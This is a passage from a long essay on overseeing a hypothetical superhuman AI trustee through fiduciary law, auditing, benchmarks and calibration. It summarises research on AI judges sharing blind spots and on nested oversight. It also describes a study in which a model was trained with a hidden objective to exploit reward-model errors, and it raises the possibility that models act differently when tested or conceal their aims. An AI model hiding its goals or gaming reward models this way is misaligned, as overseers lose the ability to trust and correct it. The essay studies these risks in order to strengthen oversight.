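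A worse reviewer with different weaknesses would be more useful than another reviewer similar to the AI ones. Seven more of the same AI reviewers would hardly change the 10.1 percent, but a human engineer who missed half of all flaws would cut it to about 5 percent, provided the engineer's misses were independent of the AI reviewers'.

AI models tend to share mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models err on the same questions beyond what chance would produce. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they matched on 91 percent, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account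 for which wrong answers the models gave and how confident they were. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. For example, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large version of Meta's Llama model 67 percent of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right only 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent. The preference for similar models persisted after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. This is a version of the problem in *Zapata*, although the AI judges had no career reasons to be lenient.

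The models in this study are old, and the trend may not continue. The trend could still explain why extra AI judges added so little in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though the experiment did not test this. The residents should choose reviewers from different developers, give them questions with known answers, and keep those whose mistakes overlap least. But this method would not detect a blind spot on questions that no human can answer, which worry the residents most.

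### Outside review of AI companies

Lawmakers and AI companies have recently begun to arrange outside reviews of the companies. These reviews mostly cover safety practices and how models behave, so they would not help the residents judge whether an investment was wise. But they show how well the conditions of competence, independence and engagement hold when the company under review knows more than the reviewer.

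Illinois has the strictest law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The first audits are due from January 2028. The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports, while neither California nor New York requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must get access to all the materials they need (DLA Piper, 2026).

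The audit covers whether a company complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework, the document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a change from making companies describe their procedures to making them show that the procedures work. The audit is a form of process review, and an auditor can do much of it without understanding everything the model does.

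Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case under SB 315, as Wilson Sonsini notes. Carahsoft gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since $3 million is only 0.6 percent of the revenue threshold for the audit rule, a large developer might prefer to pay the penalty rather than comply. If a company ran an AI trustee on another developer's model, the audit might apply only to that developer.

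The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit's report, *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), calls the accord voluntary and legally unenforceable.

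Some companies had already promised more. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic began its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those.

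OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In one of its four pilots, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human oversight (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that standards for such assessments do not exist yet and that it expects its own to deepen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access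 does not match the pledge.

Even METR's arrangement has a weakness that wider access would not fix. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In *Oracle*, the Delaware judge rejected a committee because of its own social and institutional ties. But few people understand advanced AI well enough to evaluate it, and many of them know each other, so requiring evaluators to have no social ties to the company could mean accepting less competent ones.

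AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. It also proposes that companies use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions would make hidden bias less likely, but a company could still end the arrangement after a critical report. The residents could write the evaluators' access into the trust deed, so that a court could stop the operator from withdrawing it.

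### Who checks the checker

If the residents need an AI reviewer to check the trustee, they may need another reviewer to check the first one, and so on. Part of this problem already exists. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week outside review of the tests that OpenAI uses to check its own models. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit AI developers. Someone would then have to check that the government's inspectors were competent.

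Adding levels of review can help if each reviewer is only slightly less capable than the system it checks. People could verify a modest system, use it to verify a better one, and continue until they could verify the trustee. Engels and colleagues call this nested oversight. Under some favourable conditions in their mathematical model, it raised the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. But adding levels did not help when a system had an advantage over an equally capable overseer.

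The chain also works only if every step succeeds. If each of five independent steps has a 95 percent chance of success, the chain works about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). For a chain of ten steps to work 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time. The chain could fail more often than this if the systems share a blind spot, because a weaker system might pass its own false assumption on to the system it approves.

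Courts stop a similar regress by giving someone the final decision. In *Zapata*, the judge could use her own judgment to reject the committee's recommendation, so nobody had to appoint a second committee to review the first. The final decision can still be wrong. This approach worked in *Zapata* because a judge can understand whether a lawsuit is worth a company's time and money. A judge with the final say over the energy plant still couldn't assess the forecast.

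The residents could end the chain with a test that people can check directly. For example, engineers could insert 100 mistakes into copies of old investment proposals and count how many the AI reviewer found. If it found only 60, the residents would know not to rely on its approval. Finding 98 would be good evidence that it could catch the kinds of mistakes engineers can invent, but the residents would know much less about whether it could find a mistake that only a superhuman trustee could make, or whether it would report one.

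## Testing good faith

A trustee can reason carefully and still act in bad faith by pursuing the wrong end. For example, a trustee might study the property market for six months, hire good advisers and sell a family house at a fair price, but only to spite a beneficiary who wanted to live there. A trustee can also act imprudently in good faith, as when he puts a whole fund into one local shop because he sincerely thinks it is the best investment in town.

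The difference between carelessness and bad faith often decides whether anyone has to pay. After *Van Gorkom*, most large Delaware companies exempted their directors from damages for carelessness. H2O's casebook note *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* points out that this protection depends on good faith, so a shareholder who wants money from directors with no conflict of interest usually has to prove bad faith.

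### The Disney litigation

In April 1994 Frank Wells, the president of the Walt Disney Company, died in a helicopter crash. Within three months Disney's chairman and chief executive, Michael Eisner, was diagnosed with heart disease and had quadruple bypass surgery. He wanted Michael Ovitz as his second-in-command. Ovitz, a friend of nearly 25 years, had built Hollywood's leading talent agency and earned about $20 million a year there.

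Irwin Russell negotiated for Disney. He chaired the board's compensation committee and was also Eisner's personal lawyer. Ovitz would get a five-year contract with a salary of $1 million, a discretionary bonus, and options to buy three million shares later at a set price. If Disney dismissed him for anything except gross negligence or malfeasance, it would owe him the rest of his salary, a $7.5 million bonus for each remaining year, the right to use the options immediately, and another $10 million.

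Russell warned in a memo that the number of options was far beyond normal standards and would attract strong criticism. He gave the memo to Eisner and Ovitz but to no other director. Graef Crystal, a pay consultant, wrote a letter that valued the contract at $23.6 million a year and objected to a guarantee on the options, which he thought would give Ovitz a high return at low risk. Disney later dropped the guarantee for tax reasons. Besides Russell, Eisner was the only director who saw the letter.

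On 14 August 1995 Eisner signed a letter agreement with Ovitz, and Disney announced the appointment the same day, although the board and the committee had not yet approved it. The committee met for about an hour on 26 September and considered the contract, 121 grants of share options, and a fee for Russell's work on the Ovitz deal. The members had a summary of the contract but not the draft. Crystal was available by phone, but nobody called him. The committee approved the terms unanimously, and the full board elected Ovitz president the same day.

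Ovitz did not fit in. At a company retreat in January 1996 he insisted on a limousine while the other executives, including Eisner, took a bus. Eisner dismissed him after fourteen months, and Dorsey & Whitney's *Lessons from Disney World* (2005) puts his severance at up to $140 million. Shareholders sued the directors, and the trial lasted 37 days.

Chancellor William Chandler ruled for every defendant in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2005). He found that their conduct often "fell significantly short of the best practices of ideal corporate governance", but held that the law does not make directors pay for that. The shareholders had to prove gross negligence or bad faith. Chandler described three main forms of bad faith:

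- acting for some purpose other than the company's best interests;
- intending to break the law;
- intentionally failing to act despite a known duty to do so.

He did not think it mattered why a director put something else before the company. Greed, hatred, envy and pride would all count, and laziness might too if it went on long enough. Ignorance alone probably would not. He also gave an example of bad faith that the usual tests of care and loyalty might miss, in which directors with no stake in a deal learn all the facts and then approve it to reward a colleague.

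Chandler harshly criticised Eisner for filling the board with friends and committing the company before consulting it. But he found that Eisner sincerely believed hiring Ovitz quickly was best for Disney. Two committee members, the actor Sidney Poitier and the newspaper publisher Ignacio Lozano, had done very little, but they had read the summary, taken part in the discussion and made the decision they knew they had to make.

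The shareholders compared the committee to the board in *Van Gorkom*. Chandler replied that the Trans Union directors had sold their whole company at the first meeting where they discussed a sale, with no documents and against the advice of senior managers. Disney's committee had known about the appointment for weeks, and the contract was small for a company with almost $19 billion in yearly revenue.

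Before dismissing Ovitz, Eisner asked Disney's general counsel, Sanford Litvack, several times whether the company could avoid the severance by firing Ovitz for misconduct. Litvack said it could not, and Chandler later agreed. Litvack also told Eisner that he had consulted an outside lawyer. Chandler was not convinced that he had, but nothing suggested that Eisner knew the claim might be false, so Eisner could rely on the advice in good faith. Chandler added that he would have seen the case very differently if the directors had known they had grounds to refuse the severance and had done nothing.

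The shareholders lost again when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *In re the Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* (2006). According to The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case* (2006), the court rejected the argument that deciding without enough information or discussion amounts to bad faith. Directors act in bad faith if they mean to do harm or consciously disregard their responsibilities, which is different from gross negligence. Potter Anderson, the firm that had represented Litvack, notes in *Disney Affirmed* that the court also described a process that would have met best practice.

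A reviewer who follows *Disney* must therefore find out what the directors knew and intended, which she can't infer from a sloppy process alone. Chandler could judge their knowledge and intent because he had 24 witnesses, more than a thousand exhibits and a lifetime's experience of how people behave.

### Ignoring a duty to keep watch

Directors can also act in bad faith by doing nothing. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery set out directors' duty to monitor their company. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that shareholders must show the directors ignored warnings or "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs".

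The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). In the passage that Compliance Week reproduces, the court said directors fail in their duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases, the shareholders must prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The court treated such neglect as disloyalty, so an exemption for carelessness does not cover it.

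Few shareholders could meet this standard, but some succeeded at an early stage in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in its plants. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. According to JD Supra, the board had no food safety committee, no regular way to hear from managers about food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. The shareholders alleged that increasingly serious safety problems had come to light before the outbreak, and Mondaq reports that there was no record of the board discussing them.

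Blue Bell argued that it had followed federal food-safety rules, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring anything. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that a court may infer bad faith if a board makes no effort to stay informed about a risk central to the business. However, the court was only deciding whether the case could continue. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019) notes that the court acknowledged how hard these claims are to win.

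Under *Marchand*, the residents in the invented case could test the good faith of the operator's directors by checking how they oversaw the AI trustee. The directors may not understand the system's forecasts, but they can appoint a committee to watch it for misconduct, require regular reports and record their discussions. A layperson can see whether they did. If the directors never asked whether the system was pursuing the residents' interests, a court could doubt their good faith regardless of its view of the system's good faith.

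### The honesty that no trust deed can remove

English law reached a similar position through a dispute about a farm. A 1984 settlement put land in trust for Paula Armitage, who was 17. Her trustees hired a company owned by her mother and grandmother to farm it, although the settlement forbade them to use the trust's money to benefit either woman without full payment in return. She also alleged that they had failed to supervise the company, to ask why the land had apparently lost much of its value by 1987, and to collect proper interest on a loan to her mother.

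In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered clause 15 of a settlement, which freed the trustees from liability for any loss unless they caused it by their "own actual fraud". Armitage argued that no trust deed could excuse so much, but Lord Justice Millett held that such a clause protects trustees however lazy or negligent they are, provided they are honest.

Millett accepted that a trust cannot exist without an "irreducible core of obligations", but he thought honesty and good faith were enough. A trustee is dishonest if he knows he is acting against the beneficiaries' interests, or doesn't care whether he is. So trustees who deliberately sacrificed Armitage's interests to help her mother would be dishonest even if they gained nothing themselves.

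A trustee may also break the rules honestly. If he knowingly makes a forbidden investment because he sincerely believes it will help the beneficiaries, clause 15 would protect him. But a trustee who planned to do something careless and counted on the clause to excuse him would lose its protection.

Clauses like this would be dangerous in the trust deed of an AI trustee. The residents could not recover losses caused by even gross negligence. They would have to prove dishonesty by a system that may not have intentions in the ordinary sense, and the operator's staff could truthfully say that they knew nothing about the decision. If the law recognised no dishonesty in either the system or the staff, the residents would lose even the minimum protection that Millett thought every trust must have.

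### Inferring motive from conduct

Trustees rarely admit to bad faith, so courts have to infer motive from what the trustees did. An unexplained departure from normal practice can be a sign of bad faith. The Disney shareholders complained that the board had never voted on Ovitz's dismissal. But Litvack testified that many company officers had left without a vote, so the lack of one did not suggest an improper motive.

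Concealment is another sign of bad faith, though it can have innocent explanations. Russell kept his warning about Ovitz's pay from most of the board, yet Chandler accepted that Russell was trying to help the company. Courts also ask who gained. In *Armitage* the people most likely to have gained were the mother and grandmother, whose company received the farming work.

Documents from the time can help show what people really thought. An investor in Disney recalled that Eisner had been complaining about Ovitz by November 1995. But Eisner had praised Ovitz warmly in letters that autumn, and Chandler gave the letters more weight, partly because the investor was vague about dates.

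A very bad decision can be evidence of bad faith. Millett quoted an old rule that gross negligence may be evidence of bad faith but is not the same thing. If a trustee sells a house worth $500,000 for $50,000, a judge will suspect that he was doing the buyer a favour. The judge must be more careful with less extreme decisions because, as *Trusts* (2021) observes, two fiduciaries who act in good faith on the same facts may decide very differently.

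This kind of inference depends on the reviewer's ability to recognise a bad decision. Suppose 10 percent of trustees are disloyal, and that a disloyal trustee makes a decision that looks senseless to the reviewer 60 percent of the time. If loyal human trustees do so only 5 percent of the time, a senseless-looking decision should raise her estimate of the chance of disloyalty from 10 to 57 percent:

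(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

A loyal superhuman trustee might look senseless much more often, because its reviewer can't follow its best ideas. If it did so 50 percent of the time, the same calculation would give only 12 percent, and the reviewer would have learned almost nothing about its loyalty.

The other signs are more reliable, since a deleted file or the operator's electricity contract is suspicious whether or not the reviewer understands the forecast. But a large fund deals with thousands of companies, so many honest decisions will also benefit somebody connected to the operator. And a very capable trustee that wanted to favour someone could do so without leaving an obvious link.

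### Whether an AI can act in good faith

Brown's argument that trusteeship needs a human conscience applies most directly to good faith. Yet companies such as Barclays have long served as trustees, and a company has no conscience. Courts judge a company's good faith by looking at the people who act for it. This method would not work well for an AI trustee, because there may be no person who made the decision.

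Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that a business should not have a manager that can't be subject to duties and held accountable. He thinks an AI manager would have to be capable of legal personhood. Its owners could then impose fiduciary duties by contract, require their approval for certain decisions, monitor the system and keep the power to remove it. He treats misalignment as a gap between what the AI does and what its owners wanted, so they can respond without first deciding whether the AI meant harm.

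Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards for AI systems, which would avoid the question of intention. Marks agrees that fiduciary standards can avoid it, but objects that Ayres and Balkin assume fiduciary duties apply without asking when they arise. His version of the duty of loyalty would ban kickbacks and the exploitation of users' emotional reliance. A reviewer could use payment records to enforce the ban on kickbacks without having to determine the system's intentions.

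Objective standards are useful for conduct that people can describe in advance, but weaker against harm that nobody thought to prohibit. The trustee who sold the house out of spite would pass most objective tests, because he got a fair price and took good advice. A superhuman trustee could probably find many more ways to harm the residents within the rules. Even if motive no longer mattered in law, the residents would still want to know the system's aims, because these would affect what it did in situations that no rule covered.

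Millett's definition of dishonesty could be adapted so that it does not depend on whether an AI is conscious. To test for knowledge, a reviewer could check whether the system had worked out that the purchase would harm the residents and then made it anyway. To test for indifference, she could change the residents' interests and run the system again, for example by telling it that they would need all their money within three years. If it still put 30 percent of the fund into a plant that nobody could sell for 20 years, she would have good evidence that their interests were not guiding the decision. But the system could also make the right choice for the wrong reason, such as to look loyal.

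### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Researchers have tried to discover an AI model's aims more directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks (a different Marks from the legal scholar) and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They taught it about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and it also exploited errors it had read about but never practised exploiting.

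Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used a tool that picks out concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

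That result supports giving the residents' auditors much more access than an ordinary customer has. But it came from one model and four teams, and the researchers had planted the objective. An aim that arose by accident might leave fewer traces in the training data. The model was also no more capable than its auditors, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Like a clean record, an audit that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would have been likely to find a problem if there were one. A superhuman system might hide its aim well enough to make that unlikely.

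In some ways, an AI's motives could be easier to check than a human's. By the time of the Disney trial, Lozano, one of the directors, could remember little of a meeting nine years earlier, and nobody could recreate his state of mind. With an AI system, auditors can rerun a saved copy, read its training data and examine its internal activity while it decides.

On the other hand, a judge starts with a good idea of what people want. Chandler could list greed, envy and pride because he knew them from ordinary life, and could consider whether any of them explained what Eisner did. An AI's aims might resemble none of these, so auditors might not know what to look for. They would also have to interpret its internal activity, and a human who can't understand the AI's forecast may not be able to understand its aims either.

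Full access to an AI system may well make its motives easier to check than a human director's, provided its auditors can still understand it. Nobody has shown this for a system far more capable than its auditors. The residents should still insist on access, since an audit might expose a hidden aim, but they should not approve a $3 billion purchase just because an audit found none.

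## Using results as a check

Courts that judge a trustee by its process still use results for two purposes. Before anyone has seen the process, poor results may be the only sign that something was wrong with it. Once a court has found a fault in the process, it needs results to work out what the fault cost.

### Poor results as evidence of a bad process

When workers sue over a pension plan, often their only evidence at first is poor returns, but returns are poor only in comparison with something else. In *Anderson v. Intel*, the US Supreme Court has to decide whether workers who rely on poor returns must identify in their complaint a "meaningful benchmark", meaning a similar investment that did better.

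Intel redesigned its retirement funds after the 2008 crash. It moved money out of shares and bonds and into hedge funds, which are private pools that trade many kinds of assets, and private equity funds, which buy companies to improve and resell. Intel told its employees that the new funds would lose less when markets fell and lag when they rose, and a long rise in share prices followed.

Winston Anderson, who worked at Intel until 2015, sued in 2019. *Brief for Petitioners* (Wessler, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), written by his lawyers, describes how unusual Intel's strategy was. One fund had about 6 percent of its money in hedge funds, private equity and commodities before the change in strategy, and over 36 percent by 2013. Similar funds averaged 4 percent. Over the ten years to 2018, the fund earned less than a world share index that Intel had named as a benchmark. The new investments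 were supposed to cushion losses, but in 2015 they lost $93 million while the plans' shares and bonds lost $13 million.

In *Winston Anderson v. Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of Anderson's case. The court said he could have described a faulty method directly or offered indirect evidence of one, but if he relied on returns, he had to compare Intel's funds with similar ones. He had chosen funds that held mostly shares and aimed for growth, while Intel's funds aimed to reduce risk. He had also calculated how much risk each fund took per unit of return. The court replied that a ratio doesn't make different funds comparable, and that he had not found a real fund with similar risk and higher returns. One of his own charts showed hedge funds lagging behind shares in good months and beating them in bad ones,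 which was the trade-off Intel had promised.

The court also noted that Anderson had ignored Intel's custom benchmarks, which Intel had built by combining market indexes in the same proportions as its funds. Such a benchmark can show whether Intel chose good hedge funds, but not whether it was wise to invest so much in them, because the benchmark has the same share in hedge funds as Intel's fund. An AI trustee that designed its own benchmark could hide its riskiest choice in the same way.

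Judge Berzon agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain that workers don't always need a benchmark. If a manager picked ten companies by drawing bingo balls at random, a court could infer a bad process without knowing how the companies had performed. It could do the same if a manager put much of a plan into securities backed by lottery tickets, even if one of the tickets won. She cited an earlier case about a manager who had put nearly a third of a cautious pension plan into risky mortgage securities, but less than 10 percent of two other plans he managed.

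### When nothing is comparable

Anderson also argued that Intel's strategy was so unusual that no meaningful benchmark existed. The Ninth Circuit thought he was confusing Intel's aim with its method. Other funds also try to reduce risk, even if none does it the way Intel did.

His lawyers told the Supreme Court that the benchmark rule gives almost complete immunity to fiduciaries whose strategies are novel or reckless enough. They imagine a retirement fund that has been the worst on the market for 20 years because its managers like a particular cryptocurrency. Under the rule, its workers could not cite those 20 years of returns because no other fund is similar, while workers in an ordinary fund could cite a near-identical fund that had done slightly better. Bloomberg Law's *401(k) Benchmark Standard Creates Bad Incentives, Justices Told* (2026) reports that several outside groups made similar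 arguments to the Court.

Intel's lawyers answered that a difference in returns is not evidence about process, because "every fund in existence save for one underperforms some other fund" (quoted in Legal 500's *What The Intel 401(k) Lawsuit Means For Workers In Large Plans*, 2026). They also argued that retirement funds may have different aims, and that "ERISA embraces such variation; it does not punish it" (quoted in PLANADVISER's *Intel Urges SCOTUS to Use Apples to Apples Benchmark in ERISA Case*).

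Lower courts disagree about the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026) describes a case in which the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that a benchmark may help workers make their case but isn't required.

The Supreme Court heard the case on 6 October 2026. According to the National Law Review, Justice Kagan called the workers' account of the Ninth Circuit's ruling a "caricature". She thought the ruling required them to compare the fund with a similar fund, but not an identical one. Justice Alito suggested that weak returns in one strong market didn't show that reducing risk had been a bad choice. In reply to Justice Gorsuch, the workers' lawyer conceded that returns are relevant only if the court compares them with something. The federal government supported Intel but proposed an easier test than some courts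 use. The comparison fund would need the same goals as the challenged fund, but not the same strategy or level of risk.

Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit* reported that the Court seemed likely to rule for Intel. The Court had not decided the case by 17 November, when Legal 500 still described the question as open.

The workers' lawyers are right that a strict benchmark rule protects unusual strategies best, but they exaggerate in calling this almost complete immunity. Workers can still use other facts, as Berzon explained, and a strategy's strangeness can be one of them. In the mortgage case, the court relied partly on how far the manager had departed from what he did elsewhere. It also had evidence that the securities could be very risky and that the plan was meant to be cautious.

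The residents in the invented case could point out that 30 percent of their fund went into one plant. But they could infer little about a superhuman trustee from an unusual choice, so they would need to rely on returns more than Intel's workers did, and would have more trouble finding a similar fund for comparison.

The government's test would suit them much better than a strict one. They could compare their fund with any other that aims to support a region's people for decades, however it invests. If the AI trustee did much worse than those funds for many years, it would still have to explain why, even if its methods were new.

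### What a prudent trustee would have done

A trustee that followed a bad process owes compensation only if its fault caused a loss, so the court has to ask what would have happened if the trustee had been careful.

The Fourth Circuit's *Richard Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2014) shows how much can depend on the wording of that question. In 1999 RJR Nabisco separated its tobacco business from its food business, Nabisco, because lawsuits over smoking were depressing Nabisco's share price. The tobacco company's employees still held Nabisco shares in their 401(k) plan. Without any research, a group of managers who had no authority over the plan discussed these shares for 30 to 60 minutes and decided that the plan would sell them about six months after the separation. One of the managers testified that people had suggested three months and a year, and "everybody got very comfortable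 with six months".

The shares fell sharply, though most analysts recommended buying or holding them. When managers discussed the sale again in October, they worried mainly that employees who had already sold would sue if the company reversed its decision. The company then told employees that regulations required the sale, though the manager who wrote the letter knew this was false. Richard Tatum, an employee, asked the company not to sell his shares.

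The company sold them anyway on 31 January 2000. Shares in one of the two Nabisco companies sold for $8.62, 60 percent less than just after the separation. Several of the tobacco company's executives kept their own Nabisco shares. In December, after a bidding war, the tobacco company bought that Nabisco company for about $30 a share. An employee whose 1,000 shares were sold for $8,620 in January would have received about $30,000 for them in December.

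The trial judge found that the company had breached its duty, but ruled in its favour because a prudent fiduciary "could have" sold the shares at that time. The Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one, holding that the company had to prove that a prudent fiduciary "would have" sold them.

Suppose 100 prudent fiduciaries had investigated the matter properly, and 30 would have sold in January while 70 would have waited. A prudent fiduciary could have sold, but probably would not have. The company would therefore owe nothing under the first test but would have to pay under the second. The first test excuses any careless decision that a prudent fiduciary might also have made.

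A plaintiff usually has to prove every part of a claim. But the court read trust law to mean that once a beneficiary proves a breach and a related loss, the trustee must show that the loss would have happened anyway.

Although the employees had proved a breach of duty, they lost the case after 15 years and received nothing. In 2016 the trial judge applied the stricter test and found that a prudent fiduciary would have sold the shares, mainly because a fund holding only one company's shares is risky and investors had no reliable way to foresee the recovery. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the decision in 2017, again by two votes to one.

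In *Nestle v. National Westminster Bank* (1992), the English Court of Appeal put the burden of proof on the beneficiary, Georgina Nestle. The bank had failed to review her family's trust regularly, had misunderstood which shares the trust deed allowed it to buy, and had never asked a lawyer. The fund grew by about 2.5 percent a year over 64 years, but it would have needed about 4.7 percent a year to reach the £1 million she thought it should have been worth.

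A trustee could have earned 4.7 percent, but Nestle had to prove that a prudent one would have earned more than the bank did. That was difficult because many prudent trustees then invested cautiously, and the bank also had to provide an income for older relatives. In *Tatum*, it was the defence that became harder because the test was what a prudent trustee would have done, not what one could have done.

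The burden of proof would matter even more with a superhuman trustee. Suppose a review found that the operator had given the trustee an outdated survey of construction costs before the trustee bought the energy plant. Without a comparable trustee to consult, neither side could easily show what a correct survey would have changed, so the side with the burden of proof would probably lose. The residents should therefore put the *Tatum* rule in the trust deed.

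This would be fair to the operator, because the operator could rerun a saved copy of the system with the correct survey. If the system made the same purchase in 80 of 100 runs, the operator would have good evidence that the trustee would have bought the plant anyway. If it did so in 20, that would show only that the trustee could have bought it. Even 80 runs would show only what this trustee would have done, and a prudent trustee might have decided differently.

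### What the energy investment cost

The residents' $3 billion stake in the plant was worth $2.1 billion after two years, a fall of $900 million. But if the trustee had not bought the plant, it would have used the money for something else. At 5 percent a year, the $3 billion would have grown to 3 × 1.05² = $3.31 billion, about $1.21 billion more than the stake was worth.

The shortfall depends heavily on the benchmark. In this table, all the returns are invented:

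| What the trustee might have done with the $3 billion | Value after two years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it as cash earning nothing | $3.00 billion | $0.90 billion |
| Bought safe bonds earning 2 percent a year | $3.12 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Bought a mixed portfolio earning 5 percent a year | $3.31 billion | $1.21 billion |
| Bought shares earning 10 percent a year | $3.63 billion | $1.53 billion |
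| Put $500 million in the plant and the rest in the mixed portfolio | $3.11 billion | $1.01 billion |
| Bought other new energy plants, which fell by 25 percent in total | $2.25 billion | $0.15 billion |

The right row depends on what the trustee did wrong. If it should not have invested in energy at all, the residents should compare the plant with the mixed portfolio. If it only bought too much of the plant, they should use the $500 million row. If it was right to buy energy plants but chose a bad one, they should use the last row. The residents would be tempted to pick the 10 percent row after a good year for shares, and the operator would always prefer the last one, so somebody other than the trustee should choose the benchmark before the purchase.

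The loss on the plant also looks smaller as part of the whole fund. The Ninth Circuit noted that courts assess an investment by its place in the portfolio, because a risky asset can be reasonable if the others balance it. If the other $7 billion earned 5 percent a year, the whole fund would be worth about $9.82 billion after two years, only 1.8 percent less than it started with. That shows the fund could absorb the loss, but it doesn't settle whether putting 30 percent of the fund into one plant was too risky.

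These figures are little help in judging a project that should run for 20 years. At 5 percent a year, $3 billion would grow to about $7.96 billion in that time. To match that, the stake would have to grow by about 7.7 percent a year for the remaining 18 years, which is ambitious but possible for a successful plant.

The $2.1 billion is also only an estimate. Suppose an appraiser expects the residents to receive $8 billion from the plant in 18 years. If she discounts this at 7 percent a year, the stake is worth $2.37 billion today, and at 8 percent it is worth $2.00 billion. Two competent appraisers who agree about the plant could easily choose discount rates one percentage point apart, and their estimates of the loss would then differ by $365 million.

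The residents would learn more if the trustee had written down in year 5 what it expected to happen by year 7. It might have predicted that the stake would fall to about $2.2 billion during construction, that costs would stay within 10 percent of the budget, and that the port would sign a contract. If all this came true, the fall in value would count slightly in the trustee's favour, as the lag in good months did for Intel. If the plant had cost twice the budget and the port had bought its electricity elsewhere, the residents would have reason to worry even if the valuation had risen.

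### What results can show about a superhuman trustee

As Goldman noted, a layperson can check predictions she could not have made herself, so a competence gap weakens evidence from results less than it weakens most other evidence.

An AI trustee would make thousands of small forecasts, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time. The residents can use them to test its calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match what happens. If it is well calibrated, about 700 of every 1,000 events it considers 70 percent likely should occur, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5. If only 620 occurred, that would be more than five standard deviations too few, and the residents could be almost certain that the trustee was overconfident. As with a record of investments, this assumes that the events are independent.

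A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilful. If it rains on 30 days in 100, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A better forecaster might say 90 percent on 30 of the days, when it rains 27 times, and 4 percent on the other 70, when it rains three times. The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters by averaging (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second about 0.06.

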